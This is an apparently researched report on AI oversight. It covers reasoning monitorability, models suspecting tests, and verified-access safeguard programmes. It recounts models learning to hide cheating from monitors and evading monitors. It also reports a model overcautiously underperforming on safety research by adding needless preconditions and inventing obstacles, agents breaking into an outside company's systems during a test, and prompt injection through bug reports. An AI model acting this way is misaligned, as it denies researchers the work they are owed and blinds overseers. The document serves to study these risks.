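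OpenAI researchers reported this pattern in March 2025. When they penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating on programming tasks, the model continued to cheat but learned to leave this out of its reasoning.

The usual precaution is to hide a model's reasoning from the automated graders that produce training rewards. The graders score answers and actions, while a separate monitor reads the reasoning without affecting the weights. The drawback is that a developer who sees a model planning something harmful cannot train directly against the plan. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that nothing in Astra's training put significant direct pressure on its reasoning.

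Indirect pressure is harder to rule out, since the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. In another Anthropic experiment that Exame describes, researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often made up justifications for those answers instead of recording that they had used the hints.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding informative reasoning without using a monitor at all. Their reward is based on mutual information:

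I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

C is the reasoning, Y is the model's output, and H measures uncertainty. If an output is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Reasoning that settles which it will be scores 1 bit, and reasoning that would read the same in both cases scores 0. Because nobody labels reasoning as good or bad, the model gains nothing by sounding innocent. The method improved monitorability in three experimental models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor. However, it rewards reasoning that predicts the output, so a model could score well by stating what it will do without saying why.

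### Fewer flags and less to read

By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-6 Astra is better aligned but harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures for work without written reasoning come from the UK AI Security Institute, and the rest come from OpenAI.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misalignment flags in 54,218 simulated internal tasks | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed an instruction about its own style or content | 16.1% | 60.9% |
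| Difficulty of mathematics problems solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Simulated tasks in which the reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The second row covers controllability, meaning how well a model can shape its reasoning when asked, for example by avoiding certain words. Developers want a low score because a model that cannot do this probably cannot disguise its reasoning either.

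OpenAI measures monitorability by asking a monitor a question about what the model did and comparing the monitor's answer with the truth. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier paper by OpenAI researchers, defines the score as the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of misconduct and clears 90% of innocent work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all misconduct but scores 0 because it clears no innocent work.

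At most lengths, Astra's reasoning was less revealing than Sol's by this measure, and a monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions did worse on Astra. A monitor that saw only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned the information that had influenced them.

The fall occurs mainly because Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes none. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length, the gap nearly closed in several tests but remained in two. In one of those two, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra justified them on grounds that looked independent of the opinion. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors, mostly when instructed to, though it apparently could not conceal long reasoning that a task required.

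That last limit is less reassuring than it would have been for Sol, because Astra can do much more without writing anything. Its 30.9 minutes in the table is nearly nine times Sol's figure, though the institute cautions that some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result. The institute also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and had more phrases with no clear meaning. Outside testers often get only a summary of the reasoning, and on long simulated hacking tasks up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

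### How much the flags can prove

Because the monitor behind these flags relied on written reasoning, it may catch a smaller share of Astra's serious misconduct (r_A) than of Sol's (r_S). If it raises few false alarms, the true numbers are 34/r_A and 73/r_S, which are equal when

r_A / r_S = 34/73 ≈ 0.47

The whole improvement would be an illusion only if the monitor caught Astra's misconduct less than half as often as Sol's. OpenAI does not publish how the two detection rates compare on these tasks. A drop that large seems unlikely for conspicuous acts such as deleting stored data, since OpenAI expects the actions alone to reveal highly destructive behaviour, but it is more plausible for subtler misconduct.

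The critical essay *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that OpenAI rests key evidence of Astra's alignment on monitoring, which is a serious objection to some of the results. On difficult hacking problems, 43% of a sample of Sol's runs contained speculation about other agents and how to contact them, compared with under 4% of Astra's. This may mean that Astra thinks about other agents less, or only that it writes about them less. A test with a planted message board provides better evidence because it counts what the models did. Sol followed the board's improper instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. The tests in which Astra accepted denials and access limits also count actions.

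Showing a monitor more of a model's reasoning can even make the monitor miss more violations. Exame reports a later simulation by the UK institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account doesn't give the number of records or explain the change, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Plausible justifications may have persuaded the monitor to accept actions it would otherwise have found suspicious.

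OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and it warned that models from the same family may share blind spots.

### Possible causes of the decline

In March 2026, the evidence on controllability was still encouraging. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning only 0.3% of the time at a length of 10,000 characters. In the accompanying study, reinforcement learning reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. Astra's controllability instead rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that the rise accompanied growth in what the model can do without written reasoning, but at release it didn't know the cause.

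OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. The ability to work without written reasoning improves with some changes to a model's architecture and with lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, so developers aim to lower it. Draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity are better at working without written reasoning. If this is right, avoiding bad training practices will not be enough to keep models monitorable, because ordinary progress makes written reasoning less necessary. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor this way as they become more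 intelligent, although it calls its two measures imperfect.

Less is certain about Astra's own architecture. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model uses a technique that improves its performance but makes it reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, explains this technique, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer. An ordinary reasoning model writes out a step and reads it back before taking the next. A looped model passes its internal activity through the same block of layers several times, so it can do more work between written words, and nobody can read those passes as text.

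Several OpenAI researchers objected that the report had caused undue alarm, because the company limits the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and promised more details later. In its system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the rise in controllability. Some coverage, including The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, presented this as meaning that architecture played no part in the decline in monitorability. The card doesn't claim that, and OpenAI's November findings don't rule out that architecture contributed to Astra's ability to work without writing.

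Whatever the answer, the critics' main concern is the precedent. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on a common standard for monitorability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

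People inside OpenAI were worried too. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 joint paper and by then at OpenAI, as saying that monitoring of reasoning "has no good substitute now". His colleague Micah Carroll called for companies to agree on shared limits. OpenAI defended releasing Astra by arguing that good alignment matters more than monitoring and that Astra's alignment had improved. It also promised not to accept further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit, which it did not state, without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. In November, Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI as reporting that monitoring of reasoning had weakened again in some tests.

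### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would at work. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, b its rate of misconduct in those runs and d its rate in the others. The test then measures

ab + (1 − a)d

Suppose an old model and a new one both misbehave in 2% of runs when they suspect a test and 10% when they don't. If the old model suspects a test in 10% of runs, its measured rate of misconduct is 9.2%. If the new one suspects a test in 50% of runs, its measured rate is 6%. The measured rate has fallen by about a third, although the new model would behave no better than the old one when it didn't suspect a test.

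Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found signs of this in a study with OpenAI published in September 2025. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately underperforming. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests unlike the training. But the models often wrote that they might be in a test, and when the researchers raised or lowered this suspicion, the rate of covert actions moved in the opposite direction. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from suspicion. In a separate run of reinforcement learning aimed at capability, without the anti-scheming training, the model also became more likely to mention being tested.

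In OpenAI's simulation of internal work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested more than three times as often as Sol's. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model had expressed such awareness, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This is evidence that expressed awareness does not fully explain the difference, but the check excludes only suspicions that the models wrote down. A model that writes less can suspect a test without mentioning it, so the fall in monitorability weakens this check as well.

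OpenAI also showed another model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that the simulation was fairly realistic, though Astra may notice things that the judging model does not.

Apollo tested Astra for three days before its release. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against alignment.

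A model can also look worse in testing if it takes its surroundings to be a game, because it may then be careless in a way it would not be with real systems. This makes the UK institute's hacking simulations harder to interpret. Astra completed attacks on unauthorised targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly identified the targets as fake, the result would be much weaker evidence about how it would treat real ones. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond what they were authorised to do.

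Models may write about being evaluated much more often in tests than in real use. According to Exame, OpenAI reported in November that six models had done so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In the real Codex sessions it examined, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. Some models therefore suspected a test while doing ordinary work, so testers cannot assume that such remarks identify artificial situations.

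### Underperformance that monitors missed

In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra had been doing poor work on safety research, a problem the company's monitors had mostly failed to catch. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI researchers noticed the problem in August. Astra added needless preconditions, dropped solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model.

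OpenAI then built pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on capabilities. Astra met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. Sol showed almost no difference.

Tests for open refusal or sabotage could easily miss covert underperformance. Before release, the UK institute's tests found very few refusals to help with safety research and no unprompted sabotage. In most of the sessions that OpenAI's researchers complained about, the model's reasoning contained no clear decision to underperform, according to the company's report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

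Astra's reasoning was still somewhat informative. Leaving out the runs in which Astra wrote that it would secretly limit its help barely changed the gap, but leaving out every run with even a brief ethical doubt cut it from 6 percentage points to 0.75. A monitor could look for such doubts, but this would produce false positives. In real internal use, 7.9% of the reasoning records on safety work contained an ethical doubt, while Astra explicitly decided to hold back without telling the user in only 0.25% of safety tasks.

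OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In one test, a grader used in that training gave higher scores to covertly reduced help than to an open refusal or full help, but OpenAI has not established that the grader caused the problem.

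If the explanation is right, training meant to make Astra careful damaged research that would make later models safer. The effect on researchers is much like that of Anthropic's hidden safeguard, though nobody at OpenAI intended it.

### Testing with safeguards off

Safeguards also make it harder for a developer to measure how dangerous a model could be. If a model refuses most questions about biological weapons, a low score may reflect its refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra answered 63.3% of 60 questions about laboratory work correctly. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score was 90%. OpenAI treats 80% as a warning sign, so Astra's ability could be above or below that level. OpenAI uses the higher figure to be cautious.

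This range widens as refusal training improves, which made OpenAI less certain about what Astra can do. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to safety training, not to new ability.

Safeguards outside the model are easier to remove. Testers often switch off the classifiers to see what the model can do alone, since a blocked request or a fallback answer would distort the result. But the test environment then has to prevent harm almost on its own. Suppose that refusals and classifiers would each let through one attempt in ten, that containment fails in one attempt in 1,000, and that the three fail independently. All three would then fail together once in 100,000 attempts. Without refusals and classifiers, an escape is 100 times more likely. A hacking test may raise the risk further, because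 testers ask the model to do what containment has to withstand.

OpenAI's agents were taking such a test in July 2026 when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Based on later testing, OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. This is plausible, since classifiers built to stop hacking would have had many chances to block the attack. However, OpenAI was testing its own safeguards and already knew how the attack had unfolded, and its summary doesn't include the results.

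Even if the claim is true, it is mainly evidence about the risk from customers. OpenAI could not have left every production safeguard on without spoiling the test, because a classifier that blocks hacking also blocks the skill the testers want to measure. Other safeguards do not have this problem. Cutting off the internet does not prevent a model from attacking a target inside the test environment, and a monitor can let the assigned attack proceed but stop the run when the model turns to anything else. OpenAI has also run some tests with safeguards in observation-only mode, in which they record the action they would have taken but do not take it.

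Investigators from outside OpenAI used the agents' readable reasoning to reconstruct the incident. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one of the inquiries, said their work would have been severely hampered without it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). A similar incident involving Astra might leave investigators with much less reasoning to work from.

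OpenAI paused some of its training of advanced models, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after the incident. During the pause it strengthened its system isolation, network controls and monitoring, and raised its alignment standards for models. It then resumed smaller work under stricter controls. A large reinforcement learning run for a future version of Astra stayed on hold until 28 August, and OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments when it reported this on 1 September. It extended its monitoring to all internal work in which Astra uses tools, including tests and training runs. The monitoring system can alert staff, who can stop the work. A new model also has to pass an alignment test before employees can use it.

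Monitoring is well suited to catching another break-in because an attack consists of observable actions. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor that read Astra's reasoning and actions caught every successful attack. Deliberate underperformance in a capability test is much harder to detect, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have given the right one. OpenAI concluded from its own tests that it probably could not catch this reliably. Such a model would appear less dangerous than it was, and OpenAI might release it with safeguards that were too weak.

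## Verified access: looser safeguards for users whose purpose has been checked

Verified access gives looser safeguards to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. The provider relies on evidence from outside the conversation, such as a company's registration or a tester's professional certificates, because the conversation may not show whether a user is an attacker. For example, the surest way for the engineer to find out whether her login bug lets an attacker in is to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. An intruder needs the same code and could type the same requests, so refusal training, classifiers and monitors may not distinguish between them.

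### What a check adds to the text

Let x be the text of a request and v the result of a check on the user. If the two are independent among attackers and also among defenders, then

odds of an attacker = prior odds × [P(x | attacker) / P(x | defender)] × [P(v | attacker) / P(v | defender)]

When attackers and defenders write the same requests, only the check can separate them. Suppose that 9,900 defenders and 100 attackers ask for exploits. A check that passes 60% of the defenders and 1% of the attackers would verify 5,940 defenders and one attacker. Relaxing the safeguards for that group is a small risk if a single attacker can do only limited harm.

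An identity check doesn't show what a user intends, so on its own it works mainly by deterring attackers who don't want the provider to know their names. Evidence of purpose has to come from the user's employer, past work or customers. Verified access also suits only abilities that few people need. A provider can vet everyone who writes exploits, but too many people write emails for it to vet them all, so verification does little to prevent phishing.

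### Anthropic's three tiers for security work

Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers as of December, each covering the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
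| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

Applicants show a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describe their security work. Organisations add their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must also supply proof of an established security programme and of the team's skills, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An agent is most likely to lack this last piece of information, whether the target's owner has agreed. But the confirmation is a general promise from the applicant, and Anthropic does not describe any check on individual targets.

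Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards. The biology classifiers stay in place, and every tier still bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Approved users may still run into false positives. A security firm needs a second approval to use the model for client work, which takes about a week. Under the usual form of this approval, clients receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed and don't prompt the model themselves.

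Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. An early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, therefore excluded organisations with "zero data retention", an arrangement under which Anthropic does not store their prompts and answers. A later help page, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, allowed them to join through a separate workspace with retention switched on. By December, organisations that already had an exemption for Fable or Mythos could keep it inside the programme. For everyone else, the default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company is also developing a system that would run its automated monitoring on records held in the customer's own infrastructure.

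### Restricted models and Project Glasswing

Anthropic has never sold its Mythos models to the general public. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that it then added about 150 more. According to Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*, the new organisations came from more than fifteen countries and from sectors such as energy, water and healthcare, and the Financial Times reported that they included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a wider release would need safeguards against misuse that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer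 had yet built.

Anthropic says that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws by the time of the expansion. That is an average of about 200 for each of the first 50 members. This is good evidence that defenders can use the model, but weaker evidence that access improved safety, because it does not show how many flaws the partners fixed or how many they would have found with an ordinary model.

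In August Anthropic introduced a way to share the model's abilities without vetting every user so closely. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. Customers of its Claude Security product can have Mythos 5 scan their code, but they receive only a list of flaws with suggested repairs, and cannot ask for an exploit. This removes the most dangerous output, but some vetting is still needed, because someone who had stolen a company's code could also learn a great deal from a list of its flaws.

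### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By May it had three levels, according to Machine Herald (2026), which drew on other outlets' reports. The public got the ordinary model with its usual safeguards, and approved defenders got a version that blocked less of their work. OpenAI reserved its least restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for testers who had permission to attack the systems they were testing. The programme had grown to "thousands of verified defenders", a figure that presumably comes from OpenAI.

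In June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber and opened a partner programme under its Daybreak initiative that lets vetted security firms use its models to protect their customers. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's figures, the new version reproduced 85.6% of the known software flaws in a test called CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The difference is small, but the test measures only skill, and a verified user may gain more from having fewer requests refused.

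OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers advanced cybersecurity access to Astra, then extend it to defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue. With that access, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during one of OpenAI's tests of exploit writing. Approving the wrong user could therefore lead to serious harm. Yet the document describing the plan gives no entry requirements, retention period or approval time for Daybreak Blue, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the check is.

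### Access for biologists

The Life Sciences Verification Program is Anthropic's equivalent for biology. It offers life science professionals the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biological work. The default 30-day retention also applies to Mythos here. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. Other biologists and chemists remained limited to Opus-class models for professional work.

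Average scores do not show how much verified access helps researchers in particular fields. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and the public Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model, scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The programme would therefore change little for most scientists, but it could determine whether a virologist can use the model at all.

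OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety, security controls and intended use before granting it special access for biology research, according to the company's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block help with weapons. The terms in *Trusted Access for Life Sciences* limit customers to the research described in their approved application. OpenAI can check an institution's laboratory controls in advance, but it relies on the contract and later monitoring to keep researchers to the approved project.

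### Stolen accounts and misplaced trust

Someone who steals a verified account also gets its looser safeguards. Anthropic therefore requires a second proof of identity at login. On Defense Access, API keys (the passwords that software uses) expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access bans these keys and requires login methods that resist fake login pages.

Limiting the number of users also reduces the risk of account theft. If each user had an independent 1% chance per year of having their account stolen, a team of 75 would have a 53% chance of at least one theft in a year, and a team of 25 would have a 22% chance. The higher tiers also require background checks on staff, which address the separate risk of an approved employee misusing their access.

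These controls are weaker for small companies. On Anthropic's Team plan, access applies to every user in the organisation. If the engineer's employer is approved on that plan, its sales staff also get looser cybersecurity safeguards, which violates the principle of least privilege. Larger customers can limit access to the people who need it.

Verification also identifies only the account holder, while an agent reads text by many other people. If an agent working under a verified account reads a customer's bug report containing a hidden instruction to attack another system, a relaxed classifier may allow an attack that the ordinary one would have blocked. A provider could reduce this risk by relaxing safeguards only for instructions from the user, but it would then have to track reliably where each instruction came from.

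### What users reveal about themselves

Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the photo IDs and selfies, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic can look at them on Persona's platform, for example to decide an appeal, but does not copy them. It promises not to train models on them or share them for marketing. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, but its help page does not give the length of time.

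Anthropic answered privacy concerns about Persona, the company it uses for some identity checks, by pointing to encryption and to contractual limits on what Persona may do with the data. These measures reduce the risk of misuse, but users still have to trust two companies instead of one, and some will want more than promises. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* recounts that Discord, a messaging service, tried Persona for age checks, then dropped the plan and apologised to users for not explaining the test.

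Security researchers have particular reasons to be cautious about verified access. Anthropic asks that the name on an applicant's evidence match the person it is verifying, so a researcher who publishes under a pseudonym would have to reveal their identity. Researchers' conversations are also sensitive because they may describe unpatched flaws. Retaining these conversations helps Anthropic catch malicious members, but attackers would want to steal them.

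### Who has trouble getting in

AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes an independent researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved for the programme three hours later. The newsletter guessed that Anthropic looks for public work tied to an organisation, such as published findings, conference talks or a firm with customers. This is one person's experience from the programme's early months, but it suggests newcomers without a public record would find approval harder.

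The later rules partly confirm this. Individuals can get Defense Access, but not the tier that covers writing exploits. An established testing firm can qualify for that tier with one recognised credential, such as a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm with no such credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply recent evidence of client work. Someone who has just started a business alone cannot meet those conditions, however skilled or honest they are. Anthropic has a reason to be strict, since a criminal can register a company in a day, but the rules favour firms that already have a reputation.

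According to an October version of the programme page, Anthropic may also turn an organisation down for reasons that include the legal environment where it is located and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. The company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the top tier, but Anthropic moves existing Glasswing members into that tier without a new review for current models.

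Approved users abroad can lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct, as happened under the June export controls. After suspending Mythos 5 for everyone, Anthropic first restored it to a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. On 30 June it was still discussing access for the wider group of domestic and foreign partners, who had already met its security criteria. If Anthropic had verified all its users' nationalities, it might have kept the models available to Americans. Identity checks could therefore prevent another complete shutdown, but they would also make it easier to exclude only foreigners.

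### The provider as judge

As Axios observed in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), these programmes give AI companies new power in cybersecurity because the companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the programme page lists no way to appeal to anyone outside the company.

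A security practitioner's post, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, compares the programme to banks' customer checks and questions whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection from lawsuits. Unlike banks, which have much of what they must check set by laws and regulators, Anthropic writes most of its own criteria.

In biology, Anthropic has a more direct interest in the decision. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that the company used Mythos models for protein design while blocking outside users from doing life science research on its most capable model. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the company has also built a laboratory for physical experiments and plans early-stage drug work, so some of the biologists it vets could become competitors. Anthropic says access for scientists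 is among its highest priorities. It also says it will work in areas that drug companies find financially unattractive, which would lessen the conflict.

Independent evidence about the danger would help outsiders judge whether the restrictions are justified. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks of Mythos 5.1, although it had let outsiders assess a similar version of the model for other risks.

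### A better trade-off, or a cost moved elsewhere?

In the example with 10,000 people, the check leaves 3,960 honest defenders and 99 attackers unverified. If the provider keeps its ordinary safeguards unchanged, the unverified defenders are no worse off than before and the verified ones gain. This improves the trade-off as long as misuse by verified users stays rare.

However, attackers now make up 2.4% of the unverified group, up from 1% of all users before verification. This gives the provider a reason to lower the classifier's threshold for the whole unverified group. The provider may also feel less pressure to reduce false positives once the professionals most able to complain are exempt. Either way, the arrangement that helps verified users would leave people worse off if they could not pass the check or did not want to hand over their documents. Some of them may leave for less guarded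 models.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether verified access shifts the burden of safeguards onto unverified users. In biology, Anthropic narrowed its public classifier in early August, before it announced the first participants in its access programme, so verification did not replace a better classifier. In cybersecurity, the public classifier became stricter in July and still had a high rate of false positives in September, while the company worked on expanding verified access. This is consistent with such a shift, but also with Anthropic's explanation that offence and defence are harder to separate in cybersecurity.

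To tell these apart, a provider would need to publish how often its safeguards wrongly block legitimate unverified users before and after each expansion of its programme. It would also need to publish approval rates and waiting times by country and firm size, and rates of confirmed misuse among verified and unverified accounts. The help page for Anthropic's cybersecurity programme contains none of these figures. Application records would miss defenders who never apply, so the provider would also have to survey users whose requests it has blocked.

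Anthropic could use the backlog of Red Team applications to measure how much verified access helps defenders. If it approved equally qualified firms in random order, it could compare how many flaws the early and late groups fixed while the late group waited. A large difference would show that verified access improves defence, and would also indicate how many fewer flaws firms fix without it.

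## How users and supervisors respond to safeguards

The effect of a safeguard also depends on how people respond to it. The engineer with the login bug can read each command before approving it, or approve them all without reading. If the assistant refuses to help, she can rephrase the request, give up or use another company's model. Tests of models and classifiers do not measure these choices.

### Why people approve commands without reading them

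Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve most commands and file changes. Frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Suppose an engineer needs ten seconds to read a command carefully, and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. She would spend almost three hours reading for every dangerous command she saw. In the meantime, she would see hundreds of harmless commands and learn that approving them without reading does no harm.

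Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless, so these rates don't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which may mean that they read plans more closely, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. The settings people choose are more revealing. About 62% of users had either turned off permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

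The best evidence comes from a controlled study that Anthropic commissioned. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks each command in the user's place. The table is calculated from the published totals.

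| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, a lower rate than their overall one, so adding their review to the classifier would have raised the total only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A human approver may fail on the same cases as the classifier, just as two classifiers can.

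Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue, although the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest. Even early on, testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so showing people fewer prompts would not alone make them reliable reviewers. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so real developers may take more care. The study also did not measure how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked.

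### What can replace the prompts

A sandboxed agent can work freely within fixed limits and needs the user's permission only to go beyond them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. This figure is self-reported and measures convenience, not how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented. The sandbox has to restrict both network and file access. A hijacked agent with open network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could change system files and escape.

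The risk moves to whatever the sandbox permits. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with any network access can still leak data it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can still damage its code. If the coding assistant may upload to a public code-sharing site, a hidden instruction in the bug report could send the engineer's code there without triggering a permission prompt. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network routes were among the reasons Anthropic revised its designs.

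Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced as a preview in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), relies on a classifier that can make mistakes to approve the agent's commands. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions and instructions planted in a file do not reach it. A quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. A slower second stage, which reconsiders the flagged calls, reduced this to 0.4% but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The true miss rate is uncertain because 17% of so few cases is only about nine misses.

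In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may make things worse for someone who actually reads every command, and still recommends that people review risky changes to live systems themselves.

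Data from real use also favour auto mode, but less decisively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode. They may prefer manual approval for their riskiest work, which would produce a gap even if both modes were equally safe.

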